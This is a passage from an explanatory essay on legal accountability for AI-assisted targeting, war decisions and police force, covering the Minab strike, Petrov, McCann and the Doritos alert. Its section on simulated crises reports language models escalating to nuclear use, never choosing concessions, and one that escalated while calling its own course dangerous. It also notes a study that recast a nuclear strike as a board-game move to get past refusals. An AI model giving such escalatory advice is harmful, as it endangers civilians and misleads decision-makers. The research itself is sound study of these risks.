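The third operator is troubling because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and someone with severe enough automation bias isn't aware of any. Complete trust in the machine therefore becomes a defence. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, similarly found in 2021 that even a lower standard than intent would often fail to cover people who work in teams with machines.

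If an operator clicks past an on-screen warning that a record is ten years old, prosecutors have evidence that the operator knew of the risk. The strike on the school in Minab may be an example, because officials reportedly ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers the failure at Minab so apparent that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least accepted the risk. That seems right for anyone who saw and dismissed an alert about the site, but the same facts suggest a mistake by someone who received only the finished target.

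Military law can punish carelessness that isn't a war crime. A legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) recommends Article 92 of the US military code, under which prosecutors need only show that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it. But armed forces seldom bring such charges. In 2015 US forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 staff and patients. According to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), 16 Americans received administrative discipline, and nobody faced criminal charges.

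### The commander who knows the error rate

A commander can be guilty of ordering a crime or of failing to prevent one. Suppose a commander orders strikes on 50 men whom the software has flagged as fighters, knowing that one flagged man in ten is a civilian, and tells the staff not to check. Each man is probably a fighter, but if the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are fighters is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The commander is therefore almost certain to kill civilians, even without knowing which men they are.

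Lawyers disagree about whether that amounts to intending to attack civilians. Coco cites Héctor Olásolo, who thinks intent includes results that a person accepts as a necessary consequence of their main aim, and Kai Ambos, who thinks the attacker must aim to harm civilians. On Olásolo's view, the commander who ordered all 50 strikes could be guilty even if the operator who approved one of them was not. But near-certainty can't be enough by itself, because any commander in a long war can be almost certain that some strikes will go wrong. The stronger reason to blame this commander is that they told the staff to skip a feasible check that would have spared some of the five or so civilians.

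Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard for failing to prevent a crime. A military commander is guilty if forces under their effective control committed crimes, and the commander knew or should have known but didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I similarly covers superiors who had information that should have led them to conclude that a breach was coming. A test report showing a 10% error rate could be such information.

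Article 28 is difficult to apply here because it requires the subordinates to have committed a crime. Coco doubts that operators who honestly believed the labels committed one, and if they didn't, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would solve this by treating the software as a "digital subordinate". The commander would have to test, monitor and correct it, as an officer trains and supervises soldiers, and would be responsible for its unlawful results under the "should have known" standard. This describes what a responsible commander ought to do, but it is hard to reconcile with the statute. Coco describes the usual view that only human beings count as subordinates who can commit crimes. The statute also bars courts from extending the definition of a crime by analogy. Software that only gives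 advice hasn't attacked anyone, so it is unclear what crime the digital subordinate would have committed.

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I is more useful here, because it covers breaches as well as crimes. States must require commanders to take steps to stop their subordinates when they know those subordinates are about to breach the protocol. A commander who learns that reviewers are approving names without checking them can't ignore it just because the reviewers haven't committed a crime. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders must also assess the reliability of the software itself.

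Sometimes a commander's knowledge of the likely harm has little to do with AI. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool analysed his intercepted calls and estimated where he was. Commanders approved the strike despite warnings that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. Scharf and Bazzy present this as a case in which AI complicates accountability, but on the facts they give, it seems simpler than most, because the tool found the right man and people had warned of the harm. A court would have to decide whether the harm was clearly excessive and whether the commanders knew it, as it would if a spy had supplied the location.

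### The developer

Under Article 25, a developer who deliberately built software to label civilians as fighters could be guilty of committing a crime through another person, even if that person, here the deceived operator, is innocent.

A careless developer is much harder to hold criminally responsible. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, someone who assists a crime is liable only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a company that wants to sell a working product doesn't have that purpose. To be liable for contributing to a group's crime, a developer must at least know that the group intends to commit it, which is impossible if the soldiers never intended a crime.

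Scharf and Bazzy would also count programmers, testers and procurement officers as commanders, since their choices about data and thresholds shape who ends up on a list. They do have that influence, but a programmer can't order a squadron to hold fire. Article 28 also requires effective control over the people who commit the crime, which software companies rarely have. Their employees are more likely to face contract claims or charges under national law, for instance if they falsified test results.

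### The state

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". This responsibility doesn't depend on anyone having a guilty mind, so a state can't avoid it by showing that the officer, the commander and the programmer each made an honest mistake.

A state can still argue that it broke no rule, and there may be no violation if its forces did everything feasible to verify a target and were reasonably mistaken. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* traces the uncertainty to the existing law on mistakes and argues that AI adds no new problem. Rona thinks the United States almost certainly failed to take the required precautions in the Minab strike. More than 100 US-based experts said in a joint statement on 2 April 2026 that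 the strike probably violated the law, and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

Enforcement is weak. A court such as the International Court of Justice needs jurisdiction over the dispute, and Rona considers it unlikely that either the United States or any individual will be held to account soon. The ICC has no jurisdiction over Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. The US military sometimes makes *ex gratia* payments to victims, but Kumar notes that it does so without admitting wrongdoing or trying to meet international standards of compensation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes that states should owe compensation for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even when no individual is criminally liable. A similar rule for machine advice would let victims claim compensation without anyone having to prove what an operator was thinking.

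### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its behaviour through learning, neither its maker nor its user can predict and control it, so it seems unfair to hold either responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He said a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmer may have warned of the weapon's limits, the commander couldn't predict its choice, and nobody can punish a machine, so Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, defines this gap in responsibility more broadly, to include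 a person who relies on an algorithm and lacks the state of mind the crime requires.

The argument is weaker for advice than for autonomous weapons, because a person chose to act on the output. Someone also chose the threshold, the number of reviewers and the time they get. The people who made those choices may not have committed a crime, but they can be morally to blame for a bad choice even if they couldn't have predicted the particular error. Similarly, a commander who gives soldiers an untested rifle is to blame if it explodes, no matter who is holding it.

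Heller also replies that a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank isn't a war criminal either, so machines matter only if they widen the existing gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She draws on *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), which describes how responsibility disappears in ordinary targeting. The analyst feels that the commander pressed for a low casualty estimate, the commander trusted the analyst's information, and both blame the intelligence. Software gives them one more thing to blame. Hathaway and Khan also argue that some so-called mistakes are already crimes under existing law. As of 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting that could test how courts would respond.

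Some lawyers would change the law. Jens Ohlin has proposed a separate offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Coco suggests considering negligence, or even liability without fault, with lower sentences than for deliberate crimes. He cites early experiments in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their decisions, though later reviews question that result. Fear of prison could also lead operators to reject good advice. A negligence offence would probably do the most good if it covered the people who set reviewers' workloads, because a reviewer with 20 seconds per file can't be much more careful.

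### When the nearest person takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will blame the human operator too readily. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the operator absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its suppliers. In a passage that Bo quotes, Elish describes how automated systems took more and more control of aircraft while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

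In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi missile. Its American operators had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the system but trusted it, and both members of the aircraft's crew died. Coco lists inadequate training among the causes. The operators made the final mistake, but disciplining them alone would have left the next operators with the same training and just as little time to decide.

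A court could acquit everyone of war crimes while the army still punishes the person who clicked "approve". Before blaming that person, investigators should ask whether a careful person with the same information, time and authority would have stopped the strike. If not, whoever set those conditions is at fault. But an operator who had an hour to decide and a clear picture showing that the target was a playground can't blame the software.

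### When an order may be refused

The pilot who receives an order has less freedom to refuse than the officer who received the recommendation. Soldiers must obey lawful orders. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys risks a court later ruling that it was.

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a superior's order excuses a soldier's war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey it, the soldier didn't know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". An order is manifestly unlawful if an ordinary soldier would see at once that it is illegal. Rona's examples are orders to torture, or to kill civilians or prisoners. An Israeli court that tried border policemen for shooting villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956 compared the illegality of such an order to a black flag flying above it.

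An order based on a machine's output is seldom manifestly unlawful. Suppose a pilot receives coordinates, the label "command post" and a score of 94%. If the building is a school and nobody checked, the order is unlawful, but nothing on the pilot's screen shows it. *Guidance orders, coercive orders* (Vallini, 2026) distinguishes orders that guide a subordinate from orders that coerce one. The pilot's order mostly guides, because the pilot obeys believing that headquarters knows what the building is. The pilot would usually have a defence of mistake of fact before Article 33 came up.

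An opaque model may have used a photograph or an intercepted call that people can examine, so Responsible Statecraft is too sweeping when it argues that commanders, lawyers and courts can't know the basis for a decision either. But a pilot who doubts an analyst's proposed target can have someone ask the analyst why it was chosen. If the only answer is a score, the pilot can't tell a bad order from a good one that nobody can explain.

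Orders about procedure are easier to judge than orders about a single target. An order such as "Strike every name scored above 80, and don't check them" openly requires soldiers to skip verification that may be feasible. An officer may have good grounds to object to that order even if they would have none to refuse any one of the strikes.

A person who refuses has some protection. A soldier has no duty to carry out an unlawful order, and the law requires attackers to call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. But Article 33 of the Rome Statute only covers when obeying an order is a crime, and doesn't protect a soldier from punishment for refusing one. That protection depends on national law, which gives little help to a soldier who suspects an order is unlawful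 but can't prove it.

The pressure to act on an AI's recommendation can be strong. Scharf and Bazzy quote an Israeli intelligence officer who recalled the demand "Bring us more targets". In the United States, Defense Secretary Hegseth has called for "maximum lethality" and dismissed "stupid" rules of engagement. An officer under such pressure may expect that refusing would end their career. That fear doesn't excuse a crime under the Rome Statute, because its defence of duress requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

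A soldier who is unsure can usually do something short of refusing, such as asking for a second source or reporting in writing that the record looks out of date. The report may not stop the strike, but a commander who reads it can no longer claim to have trusted the machine without knowing the risk.

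## Should leaders follow machine advice to start or escalate a war?

A leader may use machine analysis of a crisis as evidence, but shouldn't start or escalate a war because software recommends it or predicts an enemy attack. Under the law, force must be necessary to stop an attack, and a prediction can't establish that it is. Language models' advice about war also changes with the wording of the question, and often when someone repeats the same question.

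Developers can use thousands of labelled images to test software that recognises vehicles, but they have far fewer wars on which to test software that advises leaders. Political scientists have catalogued roughly 500 international crises since 1918, and Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that no crisis between great powers has ever led to nuclear use. If a program were tested on 20 past crises, it would have about a 5% chance of judging them all correctly even if it were wrong 14% of the time. A language model's training data also probably includes how those crises ended, so its success with them is weak evidence that it would judge the next one correctly.

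Acting on a prediction of war can also make war more likely, because a government that sees its rival preparing may start preparing too. Suppose each side's software puts the chance of an attack by the other at 20%. One side puts its missiles on alert as a precaution. The other side's software counts this as a warning sign and raises its estimate to 40%, so that side alerts its own missiles, which raises the first side's estimate. Both programs may assess the evidence correctly even as their advice increases the risk of war.

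A force that bombs the wrong house can stop before it bombs another, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down so that tempers can cool. Software that armed forces bought to speed up decisions is poorly suited to slowing them down.

### When a state may use force

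Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. The Charter has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs".

Customary law adds two limits to self-defence. Force must be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures wouldn't stop the attack. It must also be proportionate to the aim of ending the attack, so a border raid that kills five soldiers doesn't entitle the victim to occupy the raider's capital. This proportionality test differs from the ban on excessive civilian harm, which applies to each attack during a war.

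Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before the enemy does. Some read "occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and say the state must wait until the attack has begun. Others allow force against an imminent attack, usually citing an 1841 letter by the US secretary of state Daniel Webster, written after British forces had destroyed the American steamer *Caroline*. Webster said the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The International Court of Justice has not settled the question.

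The American and British governments now read "imminent" more broadly, also considering how probable and how large the attack is and whether the state will get another chance to stop it. A machine's forecast has some legal weight on that reading, since probability is one of the factors. But preventive war, meaning an attack on a threat that may become imminent later, has little support. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel said Iraq would use to build weapons.

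### Why an accurate forecast is not enough

Suppose software forecasts an 80% chance that a country's neighbour will attack within a month, and such forecasts have come true 80% of the time. A war that the neighbour starts would kill 130,000 people. If the government strikes first, war is certain, but surprise would keep the deaths down to 100,000. The expected death toll from doing nothing is 104,000, so striking first looks slightly better.

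The government could also reinforce the border and offer talks. If that lowers the chance of an attack to 20%, expected deaths fall to 26,000. The 80% forecast was accurate, but it only described what would happen if the government did nothing. Whether force is necessary depends on what the other options would achieve.

Even a 100% forecast wouldn't change this if the attack were two years away, because the government would have two years to prevent it. If enemy troops will cross the border at dawn and nothing else can stop them, many lawyers would say the government may strike tonight. The forecast is evidence that the attack is coming, but the government is allowed to strike because it has run out of time and alternatives.

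In the winter of 2021–22, US intelligence correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine. Washington published its warnings and sent weapons, while European leaders kept talking to Moscow. A Ukrainian attack on the assembling Russian troops in November would have been hard to justify even though the prediction came true, because there were still three months to deter the invasion or negotiate.

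Those three months didn't prevent the war, and a country that waits gives up the advantage of surprise, so more of its own people may die. But the rule also has to work for governments whose forecasts are wrong, or who want an excuse to attack. If a high enough forecast justified an attack, both sides in a standoff could be entitled to strike first. Governments also wouldn't learn from false forecasts, because once one side has attacked, nobody can find out whether the other would have.

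### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov's job was to assess such warnings and report to his superiors, who could alert the country's leaders. He told them that the system had malfunctioned, although he couldn't be sure. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missiles.

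Petrov gave several reasons afterwards. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He didn't trust the new system, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches, although real missiles might still have been below its horizon.

Petrov's doubts made statistical sense. If the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system would detect 99% of attacks but gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000, then the chance that an alarm meant a real attack was only about 1%. That autumn was unusually tense, however, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. If the nightly chance of an attack had risen to 1 in 1,000, an alarm would mean a real attack about half the time, which is close to the odds Petrov later said he had given it. These inputs are guesses, and nobody in the bunker could have known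 the true values.

Petrov's case shows that a person can rightly reject a machine's high-confidence warning by using knowledge the machine lacks, here an idea of what a first strike would look like. It doesn't show that he prevented a nuclear war, because his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles, and Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch. The system had only described what it seemed to have detected, and hadn't recommended a launch.

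Petrov's case is also weak evidence that a human in his position will usually stop a mistake. He said his colleagues had purely military training and would have passed the warning on. People know his name because he was right. If the missiles had been real, his report of a false alarm would have left the Soviet leadership even less time to respond.

### Language models in simulated crises

The first widely cited tests of language models in military crises date from 2024 and used models that are now long out of date. Rivera and colleagues had five models control invented nations in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, all five escalated at first and none followed a predictable pattern. A few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues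 compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. They found that the models "can be more aggressive" than the experts and that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers.

Payne tested newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both declared what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from what they had declared. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

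At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. In one game, Claude described the crisis as an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then escalated sharply.

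The game's rules help to explain these results. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further that turn, and a large enough lead won the game, so escalating was partly good play. Real leaders also want to avoid defeat, but they have other things to lose.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, if a president's staff added "we must decide by midnight" to a question, they could get more aggressive advice without realising why.

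A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in only one of the three games that reached it. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war. Advice to stop just short of catastrophe therefore depends on everyone carrying it out exactly.

Two studies from August 2026 cast models as advisers instead of leaders. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a game against an enemy without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, but didn't mention civilians in the instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning easily and a strike was pointless, the model still recommended launching in 40% of English runs but never in Japanese.

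A follow-up kept the question in English and changed only the language in which the model had to write out its reasoning. Claude Sonnet advised launching 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Telling it to reason at length in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%. Five of the other models advised launching in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. These rates don't predict how often models would advise a real government to launch.

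*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's place. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use.

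| Study | What the models did | How often they chose nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Played rival leaders over many turns | At least one side used them in 95% of games |
| Touchent | Advised on one move that guaranteed victory | Gemini 3.1 Pro advised a launch in 53% to 100% of English runs, depending on the scenario |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommended one of five actions in a crisis | Gemini 3.1 Pro advised using them in 1.9% of answers, more than any other model |

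The same version of Gemini recommended a nuclear launch in more than half of the runs in one study and in almost none in the other. The design of the question mattered far more than any fixed tendency in the model, so a single test is poor evidence that a model is hawkish or dovish.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues ran escalation prompts five times each, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an aide who wants that answer and asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once. The president would see that answer, stated confidently, but not the other four.

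### What leaders do with the advice

None of these studies shows what a leader would do with a model's advice. In Payne's games, the models made the decisions themselves. Touchent's and Jensen's models gave recommendations that no decision-maker received, and Lamparth's experts played without a model's help. In the closest human experiment, West Point cadets identified aircraft, and Kahn and colleagues describe the evidence on how militaries use AI advice as limited. Researchers could easily adapt Lamparth's design by giving half of the expert teams a model's recommendation, sometimes to escalate and sometimes to hold back, and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

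Until someone runs that experiment, the targeting studies are a rough guide. People deferred most when they couldn't check the advice, and a leader can't check a forecast of an enemy's intentions by looking at a video. But a leader has ministers, intelligence chiefs and allies who may disagree with the machine, and usually has more than ten seconds to decide. Leaders may also be more likely to misuse advice than to obey it, citing it when it supports what they already wanted to do.

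The greater danger may come before the decision, while staff are preparing the options. Jensen and colleagues warn that models may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers even when humans keep the final say. If a model drafts the list and leaves out concessions, as Payne's models did when choosing their own moves, even a careful president may have only ways to escalate to choose from.

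Staff can reduce this danger. They can ask the same question many times, with the options in a different order and without the deadline, and show the leader how much the answers vary. They can also require a separate forecast for each option and at least one option that offers the enemy a concession. Even then, a leader should require much stronger grounds for a step the government cannot reverse than for one it can. A phone call or an evacuation prompted by a false alarm does little harm, but a missile launch may cause a disaster that no one has time to stop.

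### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made the commitment jointly for the first time in Lima in November 2024. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that they agreed humans, not AI, would make any decision to deploy nuclear weapons. The US Congress has also passed a provision on human control of nuclear weapons.

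At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A working phone line could help more in a false alarm than a promise about who decides whether to use force, because each side could ask the other what was happening.

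President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and apparently reached an agreement on military AI that covers more than nuclear weapons. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). He added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

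China's official account is vaguer. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. They present this as Xi's view, not as an agreement with Trump, and don't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

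Bessent's phrases differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover every strike on a list of 1,000 targets, while "major military actions" might cover only the order to begin the bombing. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", since a person who approves every recommendation without review is still involved. The nuclear commitments are clearer about who decides, but they don't limit what that person may rely on. A president who ordered a launch 40 seconds after reading a machine's recommendation could still claim to have kept all of these promises.

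## How do the limits differ for police and border forces?

Outside armed conflict, an officer may use force on a person only if that person's conduct makes it necessary, and may kill only as a last resort to protect life. An AI alert can give officers good reason to go and look at someone, but it is hardly ever sufficient reason to shoot.

These limits come from human rights law. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, bans arbitrary killing. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), which interprets the treaty, allows police to use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They may not shoot an escaping prisoner who endangers nobody. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) add that officers must try non-violent means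 first, as far as possible. The principles also call on governments not to punish an officer who refuses an order to use force that would breach them, which is more protection than the Rome Statute gives soldiers. The principles don't bind states as a treaty does.

Both documents also cover soldiers who do police work, so an army patrol on a peaceful border has to follow the same rules as police. A camera tower that detects 20 people crossing at night has not detected a threat to life, even if all 20 are crossing illegally.

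In war, a force may attack a sleeping enemy fighter because he is a fighter. Police who find a sleeping member of a violent gang have to arrest him, however high their software rates the probability that he belongs to it. The Human Rights Committee also treats any killing that results from discrimination as automatically arbitrary, as *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes.

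"Proportionate" has a different meaning here too. In war, commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and enemy fighters' deaths don't count as harm. A police officer has to weigh the force against the danger the person poses, and that person's life counts. Suppose a police department bought software that ranks options by subtracting points for expected bystander deaths. It would subtract nothing for shooting a robber in an empty car park. A lawful version would also have to count the robber's life, and exclude lethal force unless he was about to kill or seriously injure somebody.

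### The Gibraltar shootings

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with force based on bad intelligence in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar were waiting to arrest three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), Daniel McCann, Mairéad Farrell and Seán Savage. Their superiors had told them that a car bomb was in place, that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers shot them dead. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car held no bomb, although police later found the suspects' explosives in Spain.

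A soldier looked briefly at the outside of the car, noticed that the aerial seemed out of place, and reported a "suspect car bomb". The court thought this meant that he couldn't rule a bomb out, but the soldiers who fired understood that somebody had definitely identified one.

The judges accepted that the four soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, and held that such a belief can justify force if there were good reasons for it at the time, even if it proves mistaken. But they considered the planning separately, and found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life in how it planned and controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border. They had also made too little allowance for being wrong, and had passed on "working hypotheses" as certainties to soldiers trained to keep firing until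 a suspect was dead.

The nine dissenting judges warned against hindsight. They argued that the risk to the town was so great that the soldiers would have had to do the same thing whether they were certain there was a bomb or only suspected one.

But the difference between "certain" and "suspected" affects how a soldier interprets a movement. Suppose half of all bombers would reach for the button when challenged, and a fifth of people without a bomb would make a similar movement out of fright. A soldier who is certain about the bomb will take the movement as an attempt to set it off, while one who thinks there is a 10% chance of a bomb should raise that to only about 22%. With a large bomb in a crowded town, 22% may still be enough to justify shooting, which gives the dissenters' argument some support. Their argument is much weaker for a suspected handgun, which endangers fewer people and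 often leaves officers time to take cover and talk.

An AI alert can go wrong in the same way as the report about the car. If software shows "possible firearm, 71%" and a dispatcher radios "man with a gun", the officers don't learn that the identification was uncertain. Under the court's reasoning, an officer who then shot an unarmed man might be excused, while the state would be at fault for leaving that uncertainty out of the message. An officer who knew that the report came from software with many false alarms would have a weaker excuse, because the officer's belief must be reasonable as well as honest.

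### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Maryland, was sitting outside with friends after football practice and had just finished a bag of Doritos. He told The Baltimore Banner that several police officers pulled up, pointed their guns at him and yelled at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

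Omnilert, a system that looks for guns in the school district's camera footage, had flagged the crisp packet. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, the district had used the system since 2023 on more than 7,000 cameras. The company blamed the mistake on the lighting, the packet's colours and how Allen was holding it.

Staff in the district's security department caught the error and cancelled the alert before the police arrived. TheHub.news' *AI Mistake Turns Snack Break Into Trauma for Baltimore Student* reports that the principal, Kate Smith, didn't realise this and told the school's police officer, who called for help. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* says county officials then asked for a review of how the school used the system.

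This looks more like the failure in Gibraltar than blind faith in a machine, because somebody knew the truth but the armed officers didn't. The police department said its officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Even if that is right, the school district and the police would still have to explain why a cancelled alert could lead armed officers to a child.

Suppose a district gets 500 alerts a year and one of them is a real gun. An unreviewed alert has a 0.2% chance of being right. If reviewers dismiss 95% of the false alarms and keep the real one, about 26 alerts remain, and each has roughly a 4% chance of being right. That is enough to send an officer to look, since missing a gun in a school could be disastrous, but the officer should know that the pupil is almost certainly unarmed.

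### What an alert adds under American law

The European court's rulings don't apply in Maryland. American courts judge police use of force by the test in *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried into a shop for orange juice but hurried out when he saw a long queue. A policeman found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. Graham had done nothing wrong, but other officers handcuffed him and he ended up with a broken foot.

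The Supreme Court held that force during an arrest or a stop must be "objectively reasonable" from the point of view of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. Courts look especially at how serious the suspected crime is, whether the person poses an immediate threat, and whether they are resisting or trying to flee. The officer's good or bad intentions don't affect whether the force was reasonable.

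An alert mainly affects the first two of these. A report of a gun in a school suggests a serious crime and an immediate threat, so arriving with weapons ready can be reasonable. The alert matters less once officers can see the situation for themselves. If the boy has his empty hands in the air, the reasonable officer has to rely on that rather than on the alert.

*Graham* focuses on the officer, which makes mistakes further up the chain harder to challenge than under *McCann*. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider the events leading up to a shooting, not only its last seconds. But a victim can generally hold a city liable under federal civil rights law only if the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. A principal missing one message does not amount to a policy, but a system that regularly lets cancelled alerts reach the police might.

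Officers also need grounds to stop someone, and two Supreme Court cases suggest how judges might treat an AI alert. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Police searched him and found one, but the Court ruled the search unlawful because they had no reason to think the caller was reliable. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Court accepted that a trained dog's reaction can justify searching a car for drugs if the dog has done well in proper tests, which the defendant may challenge.

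Software is more like the dog if it has good test results from similar cameras and lighting, and more like the anonymous caller if it has no published error rate. In *J.L.*, the Court left open whether police need less evidence in places such as schools and airports, so the search of Allen might have been lawful even on a poor tip. Even if it was, the police may still have acted unreasonably by pointing guns at him.

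### Arrests that began with a face match

Face-recognition software compares a picture with a database and returns the people who look most similar. A larger database contains more lookalikes. If the software wrongly matches one photo in a million and searches 10 million photos, it will produce about ten false matches, whether or not the culprit is in the database.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his old driving-licence photo. The report on the match warned that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. Police then showed a set of photos to a security contractor, who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft, and she picked Williams. He was innocent, but spent about 30 hours in custody.

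The set of photos added very little evidence, although it looked like a second source. The software had searched for someone who resembled the thief, so a person comparing the photos with the same video was likely to choose the same man. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or only on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

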